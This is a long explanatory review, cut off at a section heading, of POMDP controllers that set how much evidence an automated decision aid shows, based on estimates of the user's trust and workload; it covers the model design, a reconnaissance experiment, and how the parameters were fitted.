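# Choosing how much an automated aid explains from estimates of the user's trust and workload: POMDP controllers

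## Why an aid might change how much it shows, and what a POMDP is

An automated decision aid recommends a choice and leaves the decision to its user. For example, it may advise a ship's navigator to turn right, or a robot may report to a soldier that a building is empty. The advice is sometimes wrong, and the user often finds out only after acting on it. The aid can help by showing some of the evidence behind a recommendation, such as a sensor reading or a camera image, but looking at it takes the user time.

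Most aids show the same amount of information every time. Between 2018 and 2020, Kumar Akash, Neera Jain, Tahira Reid and colleagues at Purdue University developed controllers that vary it. Their software estimates the user's workload and trust in the aid from recent behaviour, then sets how much the next recommendation shows. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the controllers and reports a trial on a simulated reconnaissance mission. The controllers are based on a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

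### Trust, workload and transparency

Lee and See define trust in automation as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* restates this definition. Trust in this sense is a state of mind, while compliance is the behaviour of agreeing with the aid's recommendation, and either can occur without the other.

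A user over-trusts an aid when their trust exceeds what the aid can do. Over-trust leads to misuse, which is accepting wrong advice, and too little trust leads to disuse, which is rejecting correct advice. Trust calibration means matching trust to the aid's actual reliability. If an aid is right four times in five, a user who accepts all its advice will be wrong in one case in five, and a user who ignores it loses its help in the other four. Raising trust is therefore not a goal in itself. Ideally the user would also be able to tell which individual recommendations are good, since even a well-calibrated overall level of trust doesn't distinguish them from the bad ones.

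Mental workload is the portion of a person's mental capacity that a task demands. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, people make more errors when they are overloaded, but also when a task is so easy that their attention drifts, so performance plotted against workload forms an inverted U. The Purdue controllers account only for overload. They penalize slow responses and have no term for boredom.

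Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. In remote operation, a transparent system is one the operator sees through, as if it were not there. This section uses the other meaning, a system the operator can see into. The usual definition of transparency in this sense, from a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory by Jessie Chen and colleagues, is the quality of an interface that lets an operator comprehend an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". Akash and colleagues define the transparency level as the amount of information that accompanies a recommendation, which a controller can set to low, medium or high.

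### What extra information gains and costs

More information can help a user judge an aid's recommendation, and it often raises trust. But it also takes time and effort to read, and a tired or overloaded user makes worse decisions. If the best amount of information depends on the user's state of mind, an aid that could estimate that state and adjust how much it shows might do better than one that always shows the same amount.

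The trade-off is less well established than this suggests. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found an overall benefit from transparency, with no added workload where people were responding to an agent's proposals, although results varied with the task and the type of agent. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Taken at face value, this finding means that an aid should always show all its information, so it needs no controller.

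Results from individual experiments are less consistent. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. Students who saw additional information took 17.8 seconds to make a correct decision, against 14.2 seconds for those who saw none. The information improved their accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. These results fit the trade-off described. But decisions were faster with the fullest display than with the medium one (15.7 seconds against 19.9), and rated workload was lower (52.9 against 59.3 on a 100-point scale), probably because the fullest display used simple symbols to show how the system had reached each score. The time and effort a display takes evidently depend on its design as well as on how much information it shows, so a designer cannot assume that "high"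 transparency is the slow setting without measuring it.

The kind of information also matters. In their ship-navigation task, Pharmer and colleagues found that people used the aid better when instructions given beforehand explained which factors went into its advice. Showing the aid's confidence next to each recommendation did not help.

The most direct reason to think that the right amount of explanation changes with the situation comes from a study of shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine steer together. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) had 25 people guide a robot arm with a joystick while software guessed which object they wanted and helped the arm towards it. Telling people the current guess, on a screen or by voice, made the guess match their real aim more often. Telling them the robot's full belief, with its alternatives and confidence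 scores, brought no consistent further gain. Trust rose significantly in only one of eight comparisons, where a single box marked the robot's guess in a cluttered sorting task (5.52 against 4.56 on a seven-point scale). For a simple shelving task, 52% of participants liked the rich visual display best, but for the cluttered task only 16% did, and 48% preferred the sparse one. The study was small, measured preferences as much as performance, and did not test an adaptive display.

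Showing people more information often makes them agree with an aid more, whether or not they should, so it may not calibrate their trust. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six studies of the vehicle task. Higher transparency led people to accept correct advice more often, decide faster, and report less workload and more trust. It also biased them towards agreeing, and they got no better at rejecting wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in 320 people given explanations from a language model. They followed the AI's prediction more often than people shown only the prediction, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people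 judged used-car prices with an AI's help. They followed its advice more when they could see that its photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether the two agreed or not.

Instead of using a controller, a designer could let users ask for more information when they want it. Tatasciore and colleagues tried this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 people. Participants chose the fuller display on 39% and 43% of missions, and in the first experiment they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. About a sixth of the first group and a quarter of the second never chose it. Letting participants choose did not improve accuracy over either fixed level. In the first experiment, however, accuracy did not differ between the two fixed levels, so any method of choosing between them, including an automatic controller, would have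 had little room to improve it.

### A POMDP, by way of a toy example

A controller that sets transparency cannot observe the user's trust, and whatever it shows may change that trust. A POMDP is a model of choosing actions under these conditions. It has seven parts, listed here with invented numbers for a toy aid whose user is in one of two states.

| Part | What it is | In the toy example |
|---|---|---|
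| States | The conditions the user can be in, which the controller cannot see | Low trust, high trust |
| Actions | What the controller can do | Show the bare recommendation, or add evidence |
| Observations | What the controller can see | The user agrees or disagrees |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of moving from one state to another after a given action | Bare: high trust stays high with probability 0.9, low trust becomes high with 0.2. With evidence: 0.8 and 0.6 |
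| Emission probabilities | The chance of each observation in each state | A high-trust user agrees with probability 0.9, a low-trust user with 0.3 |
| Reward | A score for each round | 5 points if the user ends the round in high trust, minus 1 if they had evidence to read |
| Discount factor | A number below 1 that shrinks later rewards | 0.9 |

"Markov" refers to a simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Anything about the past that matters has to be part of the state or the action.

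The controller cannot observe the user's state, so it keeps a belief, which is its current probability for each state. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.6 that the user is in high trust. Out of 1,000 such users, 600 would be in high trust. After the controller shows the bare recommendation, 540 of those 600 stay in high trust and 80 of the other 400 move up, which makes 620 in high trust and 380 in low trust.

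Now the actual user disagrees with the recommendation. Among the 620 high-trust users, 62 would have disagreed, and among the 380 low-trust users, 266 would have. Of these 328 disagreeing users, 62 have high trust, so the belief that the actual user has high trust drops to 0.19. If the user had agreed, it would have risen to 0.83.

The controller then chooses again using the new belief. If it shows another bare recommendation, the chance that the user ends the next round in high trust is about 0.33, worth 1.7 points. If it adds evidence, the chance is about 0.64, worth 3.2 points, minus 1 for the reading. That leaves 2.2 points, so evidence is the better choice. At the start, the same rule favored the bare recommendation, by 3.1 points to 2.6, because the belief was then 0.6.

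These sums cover only one round ahead. A full solution also counts each action's effect on later rounds, using the discount factor to give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten rounds later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Exact solutions become very slow to compute as the numbers of actions and observations grow, and the Purdue group used an approximation called Q-MDP.

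The controller observes the user's choice, updates its belief, picks a transparency level for the next recommendation, and then repeats the loop. Engineers call this feedback, or closed-loop control. An aid with fixed transparency is open-loop, because nothing the user does changes what it shows.

The toy example rewards trust itself, which makes sense only for an aid that is never wrong. If the aid can be wrong, the reward has to go to correct decisions, or the controller will steer people into over-trust. The example's emission probabilities are also optimistic. One disagreement moved the belief a long way because high-trust and low-trust users behave so differently in the example. If they agreed with the aid with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the same disagreement would lower the belief only from 0.62 to 0.57, and the controller would be close to guessing. This is a realistic concern,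 since Pharmer and colleagues found only fairly low correlations between people's stated trust and their compliance.

### Why simpler models fall short

A POMDP combines features of two older, simpler models. One of them, the hidden Markov model, has hidden states, transition probabilities and emission probabilities, but no actions. A controller using this model could still infer from a disagreement that trust had probably fallen. But it could not work out whether showing evidence would restore trust, because the model's transitions are the same whatever the aid shows.

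An ordinary Markov decision process has actions and rewards, so it can compare a bare recommendation with a fuller one. But it assumes the state is known, so someone would have to measure the user's trust at every round. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and workload with a survey called the NASA Task Load Index. Akash and colleagues argue that a system that has to respond in real time cannot feasibly keep stopping people to ask questions. They therefore use behaviour that the interface already records, and a model that treats this behaviour as evidence about the state.

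### Where the idea came from

Researchers studying human-robot teams used POMDPs before the Purdue controllers were developed. In 2016, Wang, Pynadath and Hill used one to generate and explain a simulated robot's recommendations, but it modelled the robot's decisions and left out the user's trust and workload. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Min Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues included human trust in their POMDP and used it to improve the joint performance of person and robot.

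The Purdue group approached the problem from control engineering. In *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*, Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017) used a linear model with three internal variables to describe how people's trust in an obstacle-detection sensor varies over time. They estimated the model from 581 people's data and reported a fit of about 80% for a general population. The group added workload and transparency in two 2018 conference papers. For the 2020 article, they rebuilt the interface and the model and tested the resulting controllers on new participants.

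## Setting up the model: hidden states, signals and transparency levels

The Purdue group built its 2020 model around a simulated reconnaissance mission that people played online. In each mission, a participant searches 15 buildings as fast as possible, and each building has an even chance of hiding gunmen. Before entering each one, the participant chooses light or heavy armour. A search in heavy armour takes 7 seconds and is always safe. A search in light armour takes 3 seconds, but if gunmen are inside, the participant is injured and loses another 20 seconds.

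A robot surveys each building first, reports whether gunmen are present and recommends which armour to wear. It is right 70% of the time. Half of its errors are misses, where it fails to report gunmen who are present, and half are false alarms, where it reports gunmen in an empty building. Akash and colleagues did not tell participants how often the robot failed.

Each participant played three missions, one at each transparency level, in random order. At low transparency, the screen shows the robot's report and its recommendation. Medium transparency adds a sensor bar, which shows how much danger the robot has detected and its threshold for reporting gunmen. High transparency adds seven thermal images taken inside the building.

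The transparency levels differ in the kind of information they show as well as the amount. The bar shows how strongly the robot's reading supports its report, while the images let participants look for gunmen without relying on the robot's judgement. If people decide better at high transparency, the images could be the reason, and a different display with as much information might not help. Akash and colleagues note that theirs is only one way to define the levels.

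### Why caution pays in this task

The time penalties affect how to interpret participants' choices. When the robot reports a building empty, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen. A search in light armour, as recommended, therefore takes 9 seconds on average (3 for the search itself, plus 30% of the 20-second penalty), compared with 7 in heavy armour. Light armour is faster only if the chance of gunmen is below 20%.

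Excluding decision time, a participant who always follows the robot averages 8 seconds per building. One who ignores it and always wears heavy armour averages 7, and one who knew what was inside would average 5. The recommendation alone therefore can't save time for anyone with no other evidence. Participants didn't know the robot's reliability, so they couldn't have calculated these averages, but they knew that one mistake adds 20 seconds and the other adds 4.

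An earlier version of the task favored caution even more. Akash, Polson and colleagues (2019) set out the first model of trust and workload in *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, and Akash, Reid and Jain (2019) designed controllers for it in the second part of the same work. Both parts date from a 2018 conference. Missions had 14 buildings, and a search took 5 seconds without protective gear or 15 seconds with it. Meeting danger without the gear added two minutes. The robot was right 80% of the time, but following its all-clear still took 29 seconds on average, about twice as long as searching with the gear.

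### States, actions and observations

The 2020 model has these parts:

| Part of the POMDP | Made up of | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| States (4) | Trust | Low, high |
| | Workload | Low, high |
| Actions (12) | Recommendation | Light armour, heavy armour |
| | Last experience | Robot's previous recommendation was right, or was faulty |
| | Transparency | Low, medium, high |
| Observations | Compliance | Agree, disagree |
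| | Response time | Any positive number of seconds |

One of the 12 actions, for example, is a recommendation of light armour, shown with the thermal images, just after the robot has made a mistake. "Action" is a loose term here, because the controller chooses only the transparency. The recommendation depends on what the robot detects in the building, and the last experience depends on whether its previous report was correct. Akash and colleagues liken these two parts to disturbance inputs, which in control engineering are outside influences such as a gust of wind on an aircraft. The model includes them because they also affect the user's trust and workload. The controller has both values when it chooses a transparency level, but not the values for later buildings.

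Including the last experience gives the model a memory of one building. When the robot has just misled a user three times in a row, the first two errors matter only if they have already shifted the controller's belief about trust.

The 2018 version had the same states and actions but sorted response times into fast, medium and slow. The 2020 version kept the times in seconds and gave each workload state its own curve of likely response times. The curves are ex-Gaussian, a bell curve combined with an exponential delay. They rise steeply and have a long tail, which matches the usual pattern of mostly quick answers and a few very slow ones. Keeping the times in seconds preserves differences within each category, so a very slow answer can count as stronger evidence of high workload than a moderately slow one.

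### Two levels of trust and workload

With two levels of trust, the model needs two transition probabilities for each action: the chance that a low-trust user moves up and the chance that a high-trust user stays high. Subtracting each from 1 gives the chance of the other outcome. Twelve actions therefore require 24 probabilities estimated from data. Three levels of trust would require 72, because each action would have two free probabilities for each of the three starting levels.

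Treating trust as either low or high is crude. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) states that reliance and trust "are not binary", which reflects a long-standing view in the field. The controller's belief can take any value between 0 and 1, but it measures how likely it is that trust is high, not how much the user trusts the aid. A belief of 0.5 therefore means that the controller can't tell whether trust is low or high, rather than that trust is moderate.

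Having only two levels of trust matters because a robot with 70% reliability warrants moderate trust. No state in the model describes a user who accepts most reports but rejects those that look doubtful, so the model's estimate of their trust would rise and fall with each choice. Because the state can't represent calibrated trust, the group had to build calibration into the reward. Two levels of workload leave a similar gap, since a bored user and a comfortably busy one both count as low.

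### Agreement as a sign of trust

Compliance takes no extra effort to record and can be observed at every building. Akash and colleagues cite studies in which trust and compliance rose and fell together as a system's accuracy changed, and others that found a correlation between them in work with robots. Using compliance as a proxy for trust is still common. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), for instance, used it to measure trust in an AI's predictions, though it counted compliance separately for right and wrong predictions.

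Evidence from people's own ratings is less encouraging. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews experiments that measured both trust in automation and how far people depended on it. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Pharmer and colleagues also found fairly low correlations in their ship-navigation task.

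These correlations mostly compare one person with another, while a controller needs to know whether the same person complies more when their trust rises. Compliance could track those changes well even if some people comply more than others at the same level of trust. A small US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), comes closer to testing for changes within a person because it measured trust repeatedly. Seventeen aviators performed four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation they could switch on, and rated their trust after each of four trials. Neither these ratings nor a general measure of their readiness to trust automation predicted whether they complied with prompts to use it (p = 0.386 and 0.716). The study therefore doesn't support using compliance as a proxy for trust, but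 with 17 people it could easily have missed a real effect, and switching on automation differs from accepting a robot's report.

In the reconnaissance task, caution can also look like trust. A participant who ignores the robot and always wears heavy armour would agree whenever the robot recommends heavy armour and disagree whenever it recommends light, so the controller's estimate of trust would rise and fall with the robot's recommendations. Akash and colleagues recognised a milder form of this pattern and attributed participants' readiness to accept heavy armour to a conservative preference for risking 4 seconds rather than 20. The model partly allows for this by using separate transition probabilities for each recommendation, but it still records the cautious choice as a move to high trust.

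Disagreement is ambiguous too. At high transparency, a participant may see gunmen in the images after the robot has reported none, and sensibly choose heavy armour. In this model, the chance of disagreeing depends only on the trust state, whatever the display shows, so the controller would treat this choice as evidence of low trust even if the participant thinks the robot is quite useful and has caught one mistake.

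A user can also agree with the aid by coincidence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) had participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, then measured how often they switched when the two differed. This isolates the advice's influence much better than agreement does. The reconnaissance task does not collect a first answer, and asking for one at each building would take up time the controller is supposed to save.

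People may also comply because they have little alternative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that someone may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they doubted AI's accuracy, especially in mathematics, but used it heavily because it was available at 2 a.m., when no teacher was.

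### Response time as a sign of workload

Response time has somewhat better support. Akash and colleagues cite a standard test in driving research, in which slower reactions to a signal at the edge of vision indicate a heavier mental load. They also cite an experiment by Newell and Mansfield in which people under physical stress reacted more slowly and rated their workload higher. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) reports a similar result from a decision task with a conversational agent. Participants took 76.24 seconds on average to respond in the complex version and 53.58 in the simple one, and their survey answers also indicated a higher cognitive load in the complex version.

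Some evidence also supports modeling workload as a state that persists from one decision to the next. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of programmers reading code, AI assistance lengthened reaction times, which the researchers took as a sign of higher workload. Reaction times stayed longer in a later quiz taken without the AI. A model without transition probabilities for workload could not represent this kind of carry-over.

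A slow answer has several possible causes. Akash and colleagues found that people were more likely to enter the high-workload state when the robot recommended light armour, and explained that the greater risk made them consider the decision more carefully. Careful thought may well be demanding, but it is not the harmful overload that the group set out to prevent. Response time also includes reading time, and seven images take longer to look at than one line of text. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) splits the time people spent on AI-assisted tasks into prompting, waiting for the reply and working afterwards, but the Purdue controllers have only one response time per building.

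Very slow answers may have nothing to do with effort. Of the 221 people who completed the 2020 study, the group removed 25 because at least one of their responses took longer than about 40 seconds, which suggested that they weren't paying attention. In the remaining data, the group treated slowness as a sign of workload. A researcher can apply this cut-off after the session, but a live controller has to interpret a long pause when it happens. The cut-off also misses people who click through without reading. They respond quickly, so the controller would estimate that their workload is low.

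Other researchers have used much the same signal to measure trust. Ranes and colleagues list the time an operator takes to act on a prompt among the recommended behavioural measures of trust in automation. Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness* (2022), tested a version of it with 15 people in a simulated spacecraft. Participants chose a voltage setting with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time, and those who took longer to confirm their choice tended to report less trust. Decision time alone explained only about 8% of the variation in trust scores, but some slow answers may still come from doubt about the aid. An overloaded user may need less information and a doubtful one more, so confusing the two could make the controller choose the wrong display.

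### What questionnaires would add

The Purdue group estimated its model from behaviour alone, so "high trust" strictly means the hidden state in which people tend to agree with the robot, and "high workload" means the one in which they tend to answer slowly. A questionnaire asking the same people to rate their trust and workload would show how closely these states correspond to what they felt.

Kintz and colleagues compared predictions from a behavioural signal alone with predictions that also used information about the task and the person. For workload, the signal was the time participants took to notice and put out a small warning light while busy steering. This time alone predicted a new person's workload rating to within one step on a ten-point scale in 56% of trials, rising to 75% when details of the task and the person's background were added. For trust, decision time alone did no better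 than guessing the average score for everyone. Adding information about the task, such as how often the participant had already chosen wrongly, raised the share of variation explained from 8% to 30%, and information about participants' background and attitudes to automation raised it to 65%.

The comparison partly supports the POMDP, which also combines behaviour with context by using the recommendation, the last outcome and the user's earlier choices. But the 2020 model does not include the user's background or attitudes, which made the largest difference to the trust estimates in the spacecraft study.

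Kintz and colleagues call questionnaires a possible "gold standard", but each one interrupts the task for a single estimate. The trust checklist used in both the spacecraft and aviation studies has 12 items. Asking a participant to complete it after every building would require 180 answers per mission, in a task where most decisions take seconds. The questions would also add workload, and might prompt people to think about the robot's reliability when they otherwise wouldn't.

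Surveys are easier to use when building a model than when running a controller. Williams, Yuh and Jain built a later Purdue model from both the behaviour and the self-reports of 340 participants.

A controller can still work if its states have the wrong names, as long as they predict whether the user will choose correctly and how long the choice will take. Both predictions can be checked without asking users how they feel. The names matter more when a designer wants to explain why a policy works, or to reuse the model in a task where caution and agreement don't go together.

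### Keeping trust and workload separate

The group also assumed that trust and workload change independently of each other once the action is known, that trust affects only compliance, and that workload affects only response time. The trust and workload models can then be estimated separately, each from its own signal.

Modeling trust and workload separately leaves far fewer probabilities to estimate. Each model has 24 free transition probabilities, or 48 in total. A joint model would have four states, such as low trust with high workload, and a user could end up in any of the four from each starting state. Each starting state would therefore have three free probabilities, which makes 12 for each action and 144 over the 12 actions.

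The difference matters because some actions were much rarer than others, which limits the data available for them. After the exclusions, the 2020 study had 196 people making 45 decisions each, or 8,820 in total. A recommendation of light armour at high transparency, just after a robot error, would come up in about 5% of cases, or roughly 440 decisions. Each separate model has to estimate two transition probabilities from those decisions, while a joint model would have to estimate 12 without observing the states directly.

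Trust and workload can still change together under this independence assumption. If the thermal images tend to lower trust and raise workload, the trust model can include the first effect and the workload model the second. But the assumption excludes any influence of one state on the other. For example, images can correct a user's excessive trust only if the user has the capacity to study them. An overloaded user might glance at the screen and accept the recommendation anyway, but in the trust model the images have the same effect whether or not the user is overloaded.

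In the aviation study, pilots' workload ratings predicted compliance (p < 0.001), but their trust ratings did not. Workload ratings averaged 20.8 when pilots followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. If the same holds for the reconnaissance task, some of the agreement that the Purdue model attributes to trust comes from people who are too busy to disagree.

Akash and colleagues acknowledge that trust and workload may be coupled, but say they model them separately for simplicity. Akash analysed the coupling in his doctoral thesis, *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, and a later model of supervised driving lets the two states interact.

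## Fitting the model to people's behaviour

The model has 58 parameters that must be set before a controller can use it. The trust half has 24 transition probabilities, two emission probabilities for how often people agree in each trust state, and the probability that a mission starts in high trust. The workload half has another 24 transition probabilities, a starting probability, and three parameters for each of its two response-time curves. Akash and colleagues estimated all 58 from the choices and response times of people who played the reconnaissance mission.

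### Collecting the data

The group recruited 221 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants needed a record of more than 1,000 tasks there with an approval rate of at least 95%, and they received $1.50. Before the real missions, they did a practice mission of six buildings that introduced all three displays. The group randomised the order of the transparency levels in the real missions, which kept practice and tiredness from favouring any one level.

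The group set its cut-off for inattentive participants at the 99.5th percentile of all response times, 40.45 seconds. The 221 people had made 9,945 decisions, so about 50 responses exceeded it. Dropping the 25 people who gave them also removed more than 1,000 ordinary responses. A percentile rule like this will remove someone from almost any sample, however attentive. The long pauses still had to be removed, though. Under the response-time curves the group eventually fitted, even a user in high workload would take more than 40 seconds only about once in 46 million decisions, so a few dozen such pauses could have badly distorted the estimates.

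That left 196 people and 588 missions. The group pooled them all, on the assumption that one model can describe the general population.

### Estimating the trust model

Akash and colleagues chose the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed behaviour most probable. For a single mission, the textbook form of this probability is:

P(o₁, …, o₁₅ | a₁, …, a₁₅) = Σ π(s₁) E(o₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁, a₂) E(o₂|s₂) · … · T(s₁₅|s₁₄, a₁₅) E(o₁₅|s₁₅)

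Here o is what the user did at each building, a is the action, and s is the hidden state. π is the starting probability, E the emission probability and T the transition probability. The sum covers every path the hidden state could have taken, which is 32,768 paths for two states and 15 buildings. A standard shortcut computes the sum one building at a time. Multiplying the results for all 588 missions gives the likelihood of the whole dataset.

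Researchers can't see the trust states, so they can't estimate the transition probabilities by counting transitions. The Baum-Welch algorithm starts with a guess at the probabilities, then alternates between using them to infer the states and using the inferred states to update the probabilities.

1. Using the current parameters, it works out how probable each state was at each building, and how probable each move was between one building and the next. These calculations use the whole mission, so a user's later choices also count as evidence about their earlier trust.
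2. It then treats these probabilities as fractional counts and recalculates the parameters from them.

Suppose an action occurs three times in the data. The current parameters imply that the user was in low trust beforehand with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and that they moved from low to high trust with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. These add up to 1.8 expected cases of low trust and 0.9 expected moves from low to high trust, so the new estimate of this transition probability is 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or 0.5. The algorithm then repeats both steps with the new parameters. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and the algorithm stops when the increase is negligible.

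The ordinary algorithm is for hidden Markov models, which have no actions, so it keeps one set of counts for all moves between states. The extended version keeps a separate set for each of the 12 actions. For example, a move that followed a recommendation of light armour with thermal images, just after a robot error, affects only the two transition probabilities for that action. The emission and starting probabilities are still estimated from all the data.

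### Estimating the workload model

Each of the workload model's ex-Gaussian curves has three parameters: the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the bell curve, and the mean τ of the exponential delay added to it. The average response time is therefore μ + τ. The standard formula for the probability density is:

f(x) = (1 / 2τ) · exp(σ² / 2τ² − (x − μ) / τ) · erfc( (σ² / τ − (x − μ)) / (σ√2) )

The appendix by Akash and colleagues has two probable printing errors. It leaves out the division by σ√2 in the formula, and it starts the integral for erfc(z) at 0 instead of z, which would make erfc equal 1 everywhere. The correct definition of erfc(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(−t²) from z to infinity. With the standard formula, the two fitted curves cross at 1.19 seconds, as the article reports. If only the integral were corrected, they would cross at about 1.24 seconds.

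Some psychologists have proposed that the exponential part reflects the decision and the bell curve reflects everything else, such as moving the hand. Akash and colleagues note that nobody has proved this. They use the distribution because it fits response times well, and better than two common alternatives, the gamma and log-normal distributions.

For the workload model, the group replaced Baum-Welch with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. A typical genetic algorithm starts with many candidate solutions, which here would be sets of 31 parameters. It scores each set by its likelihood, keeps mostly the better ones, and combines and randomly alters these to produce the next generation.

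Akash and colleagues say that the ex-Gaussian curves made Baum-Welch infeasible. No simple count gives the best μ, σ and τ in the algorithm's second step, but that step could use a numerical search for the six curve parameters and still get the transition probabilities by counting. A genetic algorithm is easier to set up because it needs only a way to score each candidate, but it has to search for all 31 numbers at once.

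### The fitted values

| | Low state | High state |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: probability at the start of a mission | 0.1286 | 0.8714 |
| Trust: chance of agreeing with the robot | 0.29% | 97.87% |
| Workload: probability at the start of a mission | 0.3097 | 0.6903 |
| Workload: μ (seconds) | 0.2701 | 0.7184 |
| Workload: σ (seconds) | 0.2964 | 0.2689 |
| Workload: τ (seconds) | 0.4325 | 2.2502 |
| Workload: average response time, μ + τ (seconds) | 0.70 | 2.97 |

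The emission probabilities for trust are close to 0 and 1. Agreement is more than 300 times as likely in high trust as in low trust, and disagreement is 47 times as likely in low trust as in high. A single choice is therefore nearly enough to identify the user's trust state. "High trust" in the fitted model means little more than "agreed at this building", and the probability of staying in high trust is close to the probability of agreeing again.

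This makes the trust model easier to check, because the fitted transition probabilities should nearly match simple proportions in the raw data. But it also means the hidden state may add little. A simpler model could predict each choice from the current action and the user's previous choice, without a hidden state. If it predicted behaviour equally well, there would be little reason to infer trust in this task. Akash and colleagues do not report this comparison.

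Response times separate the workload states less cleanly. According to the fitted curves, about 15% of responses in low workload take longer than 1.19 seconds, and about 19% of those in high workload take less time than that. Slow responses are much more informative. A 2-second response is about 5 times as likely in high workload as in low, a 3-second one about 30 times, and a 5-second one more than 1,000 times.

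About 5% of the low-workload response-time curve lies below zero, although nobody can respond before the report appears. This does little harm, but it shows that the curve is a convenient way to describe the data and doesn't explain how people decide. The average of 0.70 seconds is more troubling because it is long enough to notice a recommendation and click, but much too short to study seven thermal images. Some of the people whom the model places in low workload had probably not looked at the evidence.

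Akash and colleagues link the high initial trust to earlier findings that people tend to trust automation they haven't used before, and the high initial workload to the need to get used to the system. Both explanations depend on people being new to the system, but the starting probabilities describe the beginning of every mission. All the participants had already completed the practice buildings, and in two-thirds of missions they had also completed at least one full mission. Each mission did bring a new display, which could explain some of the slow starts. The high initial trust may partly reflect caution, since half of the first recommendations were for heavy armour, which people nearly always accepted.

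### What moved people between trust states

The robot's recommendation had a large effect on trust. The chance of moving to high trust or staying there was above 91% when the robot recommended heavy armour, and lower when it recommended light armour. Akash and colleagues describe the heavy-armour result as over-trust because this probability far exceeds the robot's 70% reliability.

The 91% figure also implies that participants rejected at most about 11% of heavy-armour recommendations, whatever the display, so the thermal images changed these decisions very little. Since 30% of those recommendations were false alarms, participants caught little more than a third of the false alarms even if every rejection was correct. They had a good reason to reject so few, because the time penalties make rejecting the advice worthwhile only for someone who is more than 80% sure that the building is empty.

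Transparency had more room to make a difference when the robot recommended light armour. The fitted model shows these patterns:

- High transparency was the level most likely to move people from high trust to low, except when the robot recommended heavy armour after an error.
- Low transparency was the level least likely to move people from low trust to high, with the same exception.
- Low transparency was best at keeping trust high when the robot's previous report had been correct.
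- For heavy-armour recommendations, medium transparency was the level most likely to raise low trust.

According to Akash and colleagues, high transparency lowers trust that is already high because the extra evidence lets people spot faulty recommendations, which helps them calibrate their trust. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the model, because the transition probabilities don't depend on whether the current recommendation is right. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a user who catches an error from one who rejects good advice. Checking the explanation would require comparing how often people disagree with correct and incorrect recommendations at each transparency level.

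The pattern may also be weaker evidence about trust than it seems. A user who has conclusive evidence at each building and always acts on it would agree with the robot 70% of the time, whether or not they had agreed at the previous building. In the fitted model, the evidence would appear to lower high trust and raise low trust, even if the user's opinion of the robot never changed. Any display that makes people rely more on the evidence in front of them will weaken the link between one choice and the next.

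### What moved people between workload states

People in low workload were usually more likely to move to high workload when the display showed more. The exception was again a heavy-armour recommendation after an error. People already in high workload were most likely to stay there when transparency was high. This is unsurprising, since response time includes reading time.

Medium transparency was better than low transparency at moving people out of high workload. Akash and colleagues suggest that a bare recommendation may give some people too little information to decide, so they become confused and spend more time and effort. If so, adding a little information can speed up a struggling user, and it would be a mistake for a controller to always respond to slow answers by showing less.

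Workload depended on the risk of the decision as well as the display, and the riskier light-armour recommendations made high workload more likely at every transparency level.

### Comparison with the 2018 fit

Akash and colleagues fitted the earlier model to much less data, about 3,300 decisions in total from 79 participants. Because response time had only three categories, the model needed just two free emission probabilities for each workload state and no response-time curve.

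The main finding about trust was the same in the 2018 data, where Akash and colleagues found that higher transparency was more likely to increase low trust and reduce high trust. Because this pattern appeared in two samples with different penalties and different robot reliability, it is unlikely to be a quirk of either one. The cause could still be either a change in trust or closer attention to the evidence, since both explanations predict the same result.

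The workload findings changed more. In the 2018 analysis, high transparency was always likely to increase workload. In the 2020 fit, the effect depended more on conditions, and the advantage of medium over low transparency for people in high workload became important to the policies. The change could be due to the larger sample, the new interface or the finer measurement of response times.

### Rare situations and uncertain rankings

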